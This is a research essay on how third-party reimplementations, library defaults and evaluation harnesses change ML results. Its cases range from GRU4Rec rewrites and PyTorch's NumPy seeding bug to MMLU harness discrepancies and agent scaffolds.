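Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, found gaps that are easily large enough. They studied GRU4Rec, a network Hidasi co-created that predicts which item an online shopper will view next. The official code uses Theano, a discontinued library, so other programmers had good reason to rewrite the code for newer libraries. Hidasi and Czapp examined six of these rewrites.

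The version in Microsoft's Recommenders collection was a different algorithm. It scored items so slowly that its own example ranked only 50 of them, and Hidasi and Czapp left it out of the experiments. They trained the other five versions on five datasets of shopping sessions and measured how often the next item was among the top 20 recommendations.

All five lacked features of the original. To separate the effect of missing features from that of bugs, Hidasi and Czapp also ran the official code with the same features turned off. The table shows how far accuracy fell below that of the full official version, as a range across the five datasets.

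| Rewritten version | Official code without the missing features | Rewrite as released | Rewrite after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 30–42% | 79–91% | 37–62% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 32–44% | 43–94% | 32–49% |
| Recpack | 1–14% | 9–51% | 6–42% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 1–14% | 6–36% | 1–21% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 2–14% | 2–23% | – |

On the RetailRocket dataset, the official version of GRU4Rec had the right item in its top 20 in 49.5% of cases. Turning off the features missing from GRU4Rec_Tensorflow reduced this to 33.1%, but the released rewrite scored only 4.4%. A badly chosen starting value in its training procedure had kept the network from learning properly. Fixing that value and two other settings raised the rewrite's score to 33.9%, so the bugs explain the drop from 33.1% to 4.4%.

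Even the "as released" figures make the released code look better than it was, because Hidasi and Czapp first fixed anything that stopped it from running. They also corrected the dropout setting in GRU4Rec_Tensorflow, which had the opposite meaning from the official one, so a user who tried to switch off 10% of the units would have switched off 90%.

The comparison probably also exaggerates the losses because Hidasi and Czapp tuned the settings for the official version and then used them for the rewrites. A researcher who tuned a rewrite separately might recover some of the accuracy, though someone who copied published settings would not. Hidasi and Czapp also studied only one model, so we can't tell from their results how common bad rewrites are. A fairly faithful rewrite was possible, since Torch-GRU4Rec had no serious bugs apart from some inefficiency and a typing error that stopped it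 from running.

Similar evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five implementations of PPO, a popular algorithm, on 56 games. Three performed better than humans in half of their trials, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Even the better three differed significantly from each other in nine games.

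### Libraries that follow one specification

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that when researchers give PyTorch, TensorFlow and rival libraries the same instructions, differences in how the libraries calculate are rarely the main problem.

In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) trained a small language model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with their own library, numbat. They recorded every setting that affected the calculation and overrode the libraries' defaults wherever these differed. Before training, the two versions had the same prediction error to six decimal places. Tran and Dang measured the error on held-out examples 42 times during training, and the two versions differed by an average of 0.134%.

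Tran and Dang reached that agreement only after using the comparison to find and fix 17 faults. The most damaging was in how one version prepared the text. Chat models learn from conversations laid out in a particular format, and this version had used a generic format instead of the model's own. This changed the error by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the two arithmetic faults they fixed. Training had looked normal, with the error falling steadily, so a researcher with only one version would have had little reason to investigate.

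The study used one seed and one small model. Tran and Dang didn't measure how much two runs of the same library would differ, so it's hard to say whether 0.134% is more than ordinary variation. The ratio of 500 also comes from a single project. Still, it resembles the results for FID and BLEU, where the largest differences came from preparing images and text, before any complicated calculation.

*Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared individual functions across seven libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and JAX. The study's program matched functions that should do the same thing, such as PyTorch's `clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value`, and translated the arguments so that both received equivalent input. Both functions ran successfully on an ordinary input in 11,775 pairs, and only 184 of those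 pairs (1.6%) gave different results.

Duan and colleagues examined all 184 and classified none as a likely defect. The causes were poorly matched functions, differences in accepted inputs, differences in defaults or argument meanings, and small numerical variation. They don't say how many fell into each group. The 1.6% probably understates what users would encounter, because the program explicitly set many arguments that a person would leave at their defaults.

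They then built 676 groups of matching functions, tested them with many more inputs, some of them extreme, and found 72 reproducible discrepancies. By the time of the paper, the libraries' developers had confirmed 25 and fixed 23 of those, while 41 reports were still awaiting a decision. In one confirmed case, TensorFlow returned infinity instead of about 3.83 for the inverse of a common statistical function. The input was the largest 32-bit number below 1, which few research programs will ever use.

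Running the same library on different hardware would probably not have revealed these errors. When Duan and colleagues ran 50 of the cases on both CPUs and GPUs, each library gave the same answer on both. Finding the errors required a second, independent program. Duan and colleagues didn't examine whether any of the defects had affected published research.

### When the ranking changes

Researchers usually care more about which method scores better than about the scores themselves. A bug that adds two points to every score doesn't change the systems' ranking. The ranking can change, however, if the systems were scored with different software or if a bug affects some systems more than others.

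Machine translation papers often compare scores computed with different software. Marie and colleagues found that nearly 40% of papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier work. They also tried various kinds of text processing that translation researchers often use on the output of one leading Chinese-to-English system, and its BLEU score rose from 36.6 to as much as 39.5. The top five systems in that year's competition ranged only from 35.9 to 36.9, so a difference in processing could make a system that was no better appear to beat them all. Copying language-model scores between evaluation harnesses carries the same risk.

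The published ROUGE-1 scores of two summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, are 44.16 and 44.17. According to Grusky, BART's score appears to come from files2rouge during the months when stemming was off by default, while PEGASUS's score includes stemming. If stemming raised BART's score as much as it raised the three-sentence baseline's, BART would score about 45.8. The actual gain could differ because it depends on the summaries and the package, but even a tenth of the estimated gain would put BART ahead.

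Scoring every system with the same program prevents that mistake, but the program may still have faults that favour some systems. The trapezoidal rule, for example, favours detectors that produce many tied scores. Song and Lee compared scoring by answers with scoring by probabilities for seven answer formats, such as yes or no and a rating from 0 to 9, and averaged the results over four models. Switching from average precision to the trapezoidal rule changed which method scored higher in 10 of 14 comparisons on two video benchmarks, but in none of the 14 on two image benchmarks. These are extreme cases, because scoring by answers produces far more ties than most detectors do.

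Parmar and colleagues found that changing the resizing function used in computing FID could change which method looked best or which checkpoint a researcher would keep. They gave one example of each, so their results don't show how often either happens.

A bad rewrite of an older model also affects the baseline's score but not the new model's. GRU4Rec is a common baseline for new recommenders. If a rewrite of GRU4Rec loses a fifth of the original's accuracy, a new model that is 10% less accurate than the original will appear to beat it. Hidasi and Czapp note that most papers don't say which version of a baseline they used, and that published results for GRU4Rec are inconsistent. They did not rerun those comparisons, so it is unknown how many new models were wrongly reported as better than GRU4Rec.

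Estimating how often rankings change would require taking a random sample of published comparisons and rescoring both sides with a second program. None of these studies did this. For metrics, it would take fairly little compute wherever the original outputs are public, as they are for many translation competitions, because it requires no new training.

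## Case histories of settings that spread

When developers fix a library, the code other people have written on top of it usually stays the same, so the fix works as a natural experiment. If an error disappears for everyone who upgrades, the library was one of its causes. If the error persists after the fix, something else is sustaining it, such as copied code or old scores that researchers still cite.

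### Random numbers that every worker shared

PyTorch's DataLoader can prepare several batches at once in separate worker processes, which also apply any random image augmentation. On Linux, each worker traditionally began as a copy of the main program, including the current state of NumPy's random generator. Before version 1.9, PyTorch gave each worker a new seed for its own generator and for Python's, but not for NumPy's. Code that drew random numbers from NumPy therefore got the same ones in every worker.

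PyTorch's release notes for version 1.9 illustrate this with a dataset that returns a random integer for each of its four items. Two workers load two items each, and the program goes through the data twice.

| Version | Pass | First worker | Second worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8.1 | 1 | 340, 7512 | 340, 7512 |
| 1.8.1 | 2 | 340, 7512 | 340, 7512 |
| 1.9.0 | 1 | 8715, 5555 | 6379, 1432 |
| 1.9.0 | 2 | 1374, 996 | 143, 3507 |

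PyTorch starts new workers for each pass, and they copy the state of the main program's NumPy generator. Unless the main program has used that generator since the first pass began, the second pass also repeats the first pass's numbers.

The program raised no warning, and a user who looked at a few altered images would have seen nothing odd. In the forum thread *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*, a user found the problem only by printing the random numbers. Someone replied that PyTorch's FAQ already described the issue. Another post pointed out that the official tutorial also used NumPy's random numbers, and a participant submitted a warning to add to the tutorial.

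Documentation didn't solve the problem. In April 2021 Tanel Pärnamaa searched public PyTorch code on GitHub for projects that combined NumPy's random numbers with several workers. Among the projects he found that were simple enough to analyse, over 95% had the fault. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for a mistake this common.

The scan counted faulty code and did not measure lost accuracy, which probably varied widely. Suppose four workers load 10,000 images and draw one random number for each. They produce only 2,500 distinct draws and reuse them in every pass. If the program shuffles the images, each image still gets different numbers in different passes, and 2,500 draws are plenty for deciding whether to flip a photograph. Without shuffling, each image gets the same alteration in every pass, so the network trains on one fixed set of altered images and loses most of the benefit of random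 alteration.

PyTorch 1.9, released in June 2021, gives NumPy a different seed in each worker by default. The developers listed this as a backwards-incompatible change because the same program now produces different numbers than before.

The repair has two gaps. Some users had already added a workaround like this one:

```python
def worker_init_fn(worker_id):
    np.random.seed(worker_id)
```

This gives the workers different numbers from each other, but each worker still repeats its own numbers in every pass. PyTorch's *worker.py*, the file that starts the workers, sets the new seed before running the user's function, so the workaround overrides the repair. Upgrading PyTorch therefore fixes the fault in code that never had the workaround, but workers in code that still uses it keep repeating their numbers.

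The file also seeds only NumPy's global generator, but NumPy's developers now recommend that programs create their own generator objects. If a dataset creates one in the main program, every worker receives a copy in the same state, and the workers again draw the same random numbers.

### The missing last batch

The forecasting projects that discard the last test batch when it is incomplete copied `drop_last=True` from the code of Informer, a 2021 model, overriding PyTorch's default of `False`.

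*XCTFormer* (2026) explains that older projects used the setting to make all batches the same size. If a program averages the error within each batch and then averages the batches, a small final batch counts as much as a full one. Dropping the small batch avoids that distortion but leaves part of the test data unscored. *XCTFormer* keeps the batch and weights it by its size, which is a better solution.

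The number of dropped windows can be calculated for ETTh1, a standard benchmark of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. Its test period has 2,880 hours, so a model that predicts 720 hours ahead can be tested on 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 overlapping windows. With a batch size of 32, the program fills 67 batches and drops 17 windows. With a batch size of 512, it fills four batches and drops 113 windows, or about 5% of the test. Batch sizes of 128 and 256 also drop 113, so a larger batch doesn't always drop more. The windows are in time order, so the program drops the latest ones. When it drops 113, it never scores predictions for the last 113 hours of the data.

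The user receives an average error, with no indication of whether it covers 2,161 windows or 2,048. A researcher who changes the batch size to suit a different graphics card also changes how many windows are tested. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes setting the batch size to exactly 2,161, an unusual way to keep the test length consistent.

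The developers of the forecasting model FITS and the benchmark TFB documented the problem. *SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) then reported results from before and after the fix. The table shows the mean squared error for four models (lower is better).

| Model | ETTh1, 720 hours ahead | ETTh2, 96 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SparseTSF | 0.417 → 0.426 | 0.267 → 0.294 |
| FITS | 0.427 → 0.433 | 0.274 → 0.272 |
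| PatchTST | 0.447 → 0.456 | 0.274 → 0.274 |
| DLinear | 0.440 → 0.504 | 0.338 → 0.282 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the results from after the repair agree with the earlier ones. They do on ETTh1, where SparseTSF has the lowest error at all four forecast lengths in both sets of results. But on ETTh2, which contains data from a second electrical transformer, SparseTSF had the lowest error at all four lengths before the repair and at none afterwards. At 96 hours, it fell from first to last among the four models in the table.

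The missing windows may not explain all of that. Lin and colleagues tested SparseTSF with a batch size of 256, so the setting dropped 113 windows at 720 hours on ETTh1. If nothing else changed, those windows had an average error of about 0.59, against 0.417 for the rest, which is plausible for the hardest part of a test. The same calculation gives an impossible result for DLinear on ETTh2. At 96 hours there are 2,785 windows, and a batch size of 256 or 512 drops 225 of them. Including those 225 could lower the average from 0.338 to 0.282 only if their squared error were negative.

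The corrected baselines came from reruns by the FITS team, who must have changed more than the final batch. Scores for another baseline, TimesNet, are identical in both sets of results on all 16 tests, so probably nobody rescored it. The differences between the before and after scores therefore reflect other changes as well as the repair. Estimating the effect of the repair alone would require scoring the same saved predictions with and without the final batch.

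After several researchers had reported the problem, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) turned the setting off for everything they tested in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*. *Aurora* (2025) describes turning it off for every baseline. But the error has persisted despite the warnings. Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test code in 16 public repositories in September 2026.

| Test code in September 2026 | Repositories |
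|---|---|
| Keeps the last batch | DLinear, FITS, SparseTSF, CycleNet, TQNet, TimeBase, PhaseFormer, SegRNN, SOFTS |
| Has the faulty setting but tests one window at a time, so loses none | S-Mamba |
| Drops the last batch | RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN, xPatch |

RLinear's code dates from before the problem was widely known, but Amplifier's developers last updated theirs in March 2026. Ait Yahia and colleagues chose the 16 repositories for a survey of small forecasting models, so six out of 16 is not an estimate for forecasting research as a whole.

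xPatch acknowledges the problem but keeps the setting so that its scores can be compared with published baselines, and it points readers to separate results without it. Researchers who fix only their own test will usually look worse on ETTh1 against competitors who haven't, so they have a reason to wait until everyone else fixes theirs.

Copying baseline scores can make a comparison uneven even when a paper's own evaluation code is correct. *XCTFormer*'s evaluation keeps every test window, but many of its baseline scores come from earlier papers. If any of those papers dropped the last batch, its scores cover fewer windows and aren't directly comparable with *XCTFormer*'s.

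### Averages of averages in language-model training

The distortion that forecasters avoided by dropping a batch also occurred in language-model training, where developers overlooked it for years. The training loss measures how badly a language model predicts each token. If a batch of texts is too large for a graphics card's memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each (the direction in which to change the weights), and adds up the gradients before updating the model. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

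Hugging Face's Trainer averaged the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. If one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, this method gives a loss of 1.5, while the mean over all 100 tokens is 1.1.

Average of the averages: (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

Average over all tokens: (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

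The effect on training is a bigger problem than the misleading number on the screen. The gradients use the same weights, so each token in the short micro-batch influences the model nine times as much as a token in the long one. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, describes the difference as weighting each example equally instead of each token. Either could be a reasonable choice, but here the weighting depended on how many texts fitted in memory, and a user who changed that number would not expect to change what the model learns.

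*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) reports that Zhaofeng Wu noticed the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Anyone who compared runs could see that the training loss was higher with more gradient accumulation steps. Many people blamed rounding errors. To test this, the Hans kept the total batch at 16 texts and split it in different ways. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so rounding could not be the main cause.

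The faulty method can make the loss too high or too low, although it was too high in their runs. Their proof that it always gives a higher loss assumes that every text has the same total loss, which means that short texts have more loss per token. Swapping the two mean losses in the example above gives a correct average of 1.9, while the faulty one is still 1.5.

Two days after publishing their post, they reported working with Hugging Face to repair its trainers. The problem had first been reported three years earlier, so the delay had little to do with how hard it was to fix. The Tulu team had encountered the problem independently when models trained with their own software performed differently from models trained on Google's TPU chips. The team switched to summing the losses instead of averaging them and adjusted the learning rate to compensate.

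Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found the same fault in three other training frameworks: OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. The developers of verl fixed it in November 2025. The other two frameworks still had it in April 2026, 18 months after Hugging Face fixed it.

Limozin and colleagues trace the fault to code for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining programs usually pack texts together so that every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, which makes an average of the micro-batch averages correct. The calculation became wrong when developers reused it for question-and-answer data of varying length.

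Besides the averaging fault, they found another in DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for training large models. When DeepSpeed moved part of its work to the main processor to save memory, only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the step that updates the model, so the other micro-batches had no effect. To measure the averaging fault's effect, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, repairing one fault at a time.

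| Faults repaired in OpenRLHF training | Average score over six tests | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 54.0 | 0.2 |

Fixing the averaging fault added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 points after the other fault was fixed. With three runs of each version, the first gain is well within ordinary variation and the second is only slightly outside it. The averaging fault, though famous, may therefore have had little effect here, whereas the more obscure fault lowered the result by about five points.

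Those five points affected published conclusions. Several research groups had reported that new methods mixing learning from worked solutions with learning by trial and reward beat the standard approach of doing one after the other. At least some of the baselines for the standard approach came from software with the DeepSpeed fault. The new methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the fault weakened only the baselines.

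With the repairs, the standard approach averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, while the best published result for a mixed method was 53.2. Limozin and colleagues do not conclude that mixing can't help, since nobody had tried it on top of a properly trained model. Software also did not weaken every baseline. The group that scored 53.2 had used a learning rate ten times lower than the others, which by itself produced a poor baseline. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the exact training setup for two other groups.

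### Episodes that only ran out of time

OpenAI's Gym, released in 2016, gave reinforcement-learning researchers a standard way to connect an agent, the program that learns, to a simulated environment that rewards it. After each action, the environment returned four values, including `done`, a flag that indicated whether the episode was over.

An episode can end because something final has happened, such as a pole falling over, or because the simulator has reached a time limit. Gym's `done` was true in both cases. The difference matters because many agents learn by estimating the total future reward from each situation. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

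target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × estimated value of the next situation

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the pole has fallen, there will be no more reward, so the last term should be zero. If the episode has reached its time limit, the pole is still standing and only the recording has stopped.

In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that could balance the pole forever would have a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

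| What happened | Target with a single `done` flag | Correct target for endless balancing |
|---|---|---|
| The pole stays up and the episode continues | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 | 100 |
| The pole falls | 1 | 1 |
| The pole stays up but the time limit ends the episode | 1 | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 |

The agent observes the cart and the pole but not the elapsed time, so it receives contradictory targets for identical observations. If an agent balances perfectly and the limit is 500 steps, one step in 500 has the wrong target. The value estimate then converges to the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × (499/500) × V, which is about 83 instead of 100. In CartPole, this error may not change what the agent does, because it lowers the value of all good positions by a similar amount. The risk is greater when limits are short or important rewards come late.

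In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Fabio Pardo and colleagues distinguished two purposes of a time limit. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the agent should still include the rewards it expects after the limit. If the task actually ends at the limit, a target of 1 is right, but the agent needs to see how much time remains. An algorithm can't determine from one flag which purpose the environment's designer intended.

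Gym later recorded time-limit endings in `info`, a collection of optional extras, so anyone implementing an algorithm had to know to check there. In 2022 its maintainers claimed, without giving a count, that most deep reinforcement learning implementations were wrong for this reason. Version 0.26 replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` for real endings and `truncated` for interruptions.

This repair couldn't take effect unnoticed. The environment now returned five values instead of four, so old programs stopped with an error until someone edited them. PyTorch made a similar trade-off when it made its default for loading saved models safer. An error message forces users to learn of the change, but it doesn't make them think about the reason. The quickest way to get an old program running again is to add one line:

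```python
done = terminated or truncated
```

The line is correct for deciding when to restart the environment, but a program that also uses `done` in the learning target reintroduces the original fault.

### Random action repeats in Atari games

Many reinforcement-learning papers test agents on Atari games. The original consoles had no good source of randomness, and the emulator starts each game the same way, so the same sequence of button presses always produces the same result. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence without responding to the screen.

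In 2018, Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the emulator has a 25% chance at each frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. If a memorised list of actions depends on 50 exactly timed changes, the chance that all 50 happen on time is 0.75^50, or less than one in a million. An agent that watches the screen can recover from most of the delays.

Gym twice changed whether its Atari environments repeated actions at random by default. The first environments, with names ending in "v0", did. The "v4" environments did not, and the "v5" environments, introduced in 2021, restored the random repeats. Plain `Pong-v4` still skipped a random number of frames after each action, but a researcher who typed `PongNoFrameskip-v4` got a predictable game without seeing a setting for randomness.

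The two defaults define different tests, so neither is a bug. Because the version is part of the name, old programs keep running the old test, which is useful for repeating earlier results, but the newer default had no effect on existing code. If the random repeats make the game harder, comparing a new method's "v5" score with a published "v4" score puts the new method at a disadvantage. In forecasting, by contrast, keeping the old setting made results look better.

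### What an upgrade can and can't repair

The NumPy fault is the clearest case of a library causing an error. The same program produces repeated numbers under PyTorch 1.8.1 but not under 1.9.0, even though the user's knowledge, the task and the pressure to publish are unchanged. The effect on research results is harder to determine, because version 1.9 contains more than 3,400 code changes and any of them could cause a difference in accuracy between the versions. Limozin and colleagues avoided that problem by repairing one fault at a time within the same software.

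In forecasting, the error had to be fixed separately in every repository, as one would expect if it spread through copied examples. Library developers could still have limited the damage, for example by adding a warning to the DataLoader that showed how many rows it had dropped. Running the copied code would have triggered the warning too.

Gradient accumulation falls between the two. Hugging Face's fix reached Trainer users who upgraded, but developers of separate frameworks had to find the bug again or hear about it. Having several frameworks did help people find bugs, however. The Tulu team and Limozin's team both found bugs because two independent programs that should have given the same results didn't.

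Many research projects never upgrade their libraries. Researchers are often advised to record exact library versions so that other people can rerun their code, but a project pinned to PyTorch 1.8.1 will keep repeating its random numbers for as long as anyone runs it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 scan to see how many projects still have the NumPy fault. A new scan would need to check each project's PyTorch version as well as its code. Comparing projects that upgraded with those that didn't would show how far the fix had spread, but not its effect on accuracy, since teams that keep their software up to date probably differ in other ways.

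### Faults that nobody noticed

These cases are well known because someone noticed a symptom, traced it to a short and memorable cause, and wrote about it for a large audience. All the software was open, so outsiders could check the explanation. Faults are much less likely to become known if they are in private code or little-used functions, or if they have no visible symptom. Nobody writes a case history about a default that prevented a mistake, either. Famous cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often libraries cause errors, or whether their defaults do more harm than good.

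The attention a fault receives is also a poor guide to the damage it does. The averaging fault attracted wide attention, but fixing it improved results by less than a point when Limozin and colleagues did so. The DeepSpeed fault entered the library in September 2024 and weakened baselines in several papers before the same group found it.

PyTorch's release notes for version 1.9 describe a bug that attracted much less attention than the NumPy one. From version 1.6 to 1.8.1, attention layers, a basic part of most language models, kept bias terms (constants added to the output) in their last step even when the user turned them off. These constants started at zero but could change during training, so a paper could have reported results for a model without bias terms when the model actually had them. The effect on accuracy was probably small, but it's unlikely that anyone checked.

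Release notes would be a fairer sample than famous cases. A researcher could randomly select bug fixes and changed defaults from several libraries' notes, find public projects that used the affected functions, and rerun each project with only that change reversed. Most of the changes would probably not affect the results. The sample would still miss undiscovered bugs, but it would give a first estimate of how often a changed default alters a published conclusion.

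## Evaluation tools for language models and agents

The software used to test a trained model can affect the model's score. Researchers usually run language models through an evaluation harness, which presents benchmark questions, collects the answers and scores them. One command can run dozens of benchmarks, and the user can leave almost every setting at its default.

### From question to score

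Suppose a benchmark asks why the sky is blue and offers four answers:

- A. Airborne dust
- B. Air scatters short wavelengths of light more strongly
- C. Reflection from oceans
- D. Ozone absorbing red

The harness first turns the question and its options into a prompt. It may name the subject, put "Question:" in front, and either list the options with letters or leave them out. A task file in the harness normally fixes the wording. It also sets the number of solved examples that come before the question to show the model what form of answer to give.

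The next choice is whether the harness sends the question as plain text or inside a chat template, the special markers that show a conversational model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The model may perform worse on plain text, just as the wrong format distorted training in Tran and Dang's comparison.

The software that runs the model needs decoding settings, such as the temperature and the maximum output length. These may come from the evaluation harness, the software itself or a file supplied with the model. If a model reaches the length limit while still reasoning, it gives no answer and usually gets no point. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five ways of running the same small models, including Hugging Face's library, vLLM and Ollama. These programs can differ in how they apply the chat template, divide text into tokens, set the decoding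 values and clean up the output, so a researcher who switches programs only to save time may change all four.

Finally, the harness has to identify the model's answer. In a hypothetical example, each word is one token, and once the model has written an option's letter, it gives each word of that option a probability of 0.5. Its first-token probabilities are 0.30 for "The", 0.25 for B, 0.20 for A, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D.

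| Scoring rule | Two highest values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only the four letters | B 0.25, A 0.20 | Right |
| Take the model's most likely first token | "The" 0.30, B 0.25 | Wrong |
| Compare whole options, letter and text | A 0.05, C 0.01 | Wrong |
| Compare whole options, averaged per token | B 0.46, A 0.37 | Right |

The third rule multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an option, so it penalises long answers. B scores 0.25 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.001, while A scores 0.20 × 0.5² = 0.05. The fourth rule takes the geometric mean of the same probabilities, which removes most of the penalty.

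When a model reasons before answering, the harness lets it write freely and then searches the text for its choice. If the search looks for "The answer is B", the harness can mark a response that ends with "so it must be B" as wrong even when B is correct.

Even the final score depends on whether results are averaged over questions or over subjects. A model that gets 50% of 1,500 law questions and 90% of 100 astronomy questions right scores 52.5% averaged over questions and 70% averaged over subjects. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that this choice changes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, by several percentage points. Papers often don't state which average they used.

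### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, readers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used lm-eval, a harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted code from MMLU's creators. Hugging Face ran both implementations and Stanford's HELM harness on the same models.

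| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original code compared the four letters, HELM took the text that the model generated, and lm-eval compared whole options, as in the first three rules of the sky example. Falcon-40B came third of these five models under the first two rules and first under lm-eval's. GPT-NeoX-20B scored about the same as random guessing (25%) under the first two rules, but higher under lm-eval's, which takes the text of the answers into account. Weak models can probably tell a plausible answer from an implausible one before they learn to identify answers by letter.

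The prompts also differed slightly; lm-eval left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". Hugging Face didn't test the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap each caused. Scoring whole options is the more likely cause, because the original code and HELM also used slightly different prompts from each other, and their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points.

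Volunteers soon changed lm-eval to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. Both versions had calculated their scores correctly, but readers had compared two different measurements with the same name, as translation researchers did with BLEU. In this case, because the ranking ran on one shared harness, changing the harness could correct everyone's comparison at once.

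A shared harness doesn't help when developers publish scores from their own code. In 2024 Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* still described MMLU scores as hard to compare. Stanford responded by testing every model with the same simple prompts and publishing every prompt and prediction.

### Who chooses the default

Tests by Biderman and colleagues, who develop lm-eval, show how much a model's score depends on the prompt. They scored five models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, using two common prompt styles. A cloze prompt gives only the question, and lm-eval compares the probabilities of the answers' text. An MMLU-style prompt also lists the answers with letters, and lm-eval compares the probabilities of the letters.

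| Model | Cloze | MMLU-style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points with one prompt style and by 46 with the other. On the easier half of ARC, EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with cloze prompts and 26.5% with MMLU-style prompts. Biderman and colleagues write that if MMLU-style prompts had been standard when they tested the model, they might have concluded that their training data was worthless and wasted a lot of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

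No prompt is correct for every model, so lm-eval's developers need a rule for choosing the default. They first follow any procedure that the people who train language models agree on. If there is none, they use an unambiguous official implementation, then a procedure that evaluators agree on, and finally whichever common version they prefer. They put the people who train models first partly because many of them don't release their models, so others have to copy the published method to get comparable scores.

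This makes comparisons easier, but it also lets companies influence how their own models are evaluated. Biderman and colleagues themselves describe evaluations as advertisements. A developer whose model does best with a certain prompt has a reason to publish scores with that prompt, and if rivals use it too, it becomes the harness's default. The rule is probably still better than letting each user choose a prompt, since users would have the same incentive and their choices would be less consistent.

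People can also optimize models for a popular default. Some trained their models to suit the separator characters in particular versions of lm-eval, which raised the models' rank on the leaderboard without making them more capable.

By default, lm-eval prints a standard error beside every score, which helps guard against overconfidence. The standard error estimates how much the score would change with a different set of similar questions, but it doesn't account for the choice of prompt. Changing the prompt moved Mixtral's score by almost 25 points, when the 95% margin of error from sampling was less than 3. A reader could easily mistake the printed error for the total uncertainty.

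### Harness differences in 2025 and 2026

Recent disagreements between harnesses are often smaller. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on models that refine a passage of text in several passes, rescored three groups' earlier models with its own harness. The 18 new scores differed from the published figures by a median of about two points. The two large exceptions were both on programming tests. In one, Dream-7B scored 44.5% on HumanEval instead of the published 57.9%, a difference of 22 of the 164 problems. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the code was generated or processed afterwards.

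A two-point difference is harmless if it affects every model equally, but it can reverse a close comparison between a score from a paper and one from a new run. The exceptions also suggest that programming tests, where the harness has to extract a working program from a longer answer, deserve more suspicion than multiple-choice tests.

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The software around it, called a scaffold, supplies the instructions and tools, handles errors, shortens the history when it grows too long, and limits the number of steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On another leaderboard, results for a single model differed by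 up to nearly 48 points between scaffolds.

The paper concludes that such a score describes an agent, meaning the model and scaffold together, and not the model alone. That seems right, but giving every model the same scaffold doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Hidasi and Czapp's test of recommender software had the same problem because it used settings tuned for one version on all the others.

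*UniACE* (2026) put several agent benchmarks into one framework and found that some scores rose and others fell. On a database task, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points, and the gap between it and Llama-2-70B shrank from 23.7 points to 7.8. If GPT-3.5-Turbo was still ahead, Llama-2-70B must have gained about 42 points without any change to the model itself.

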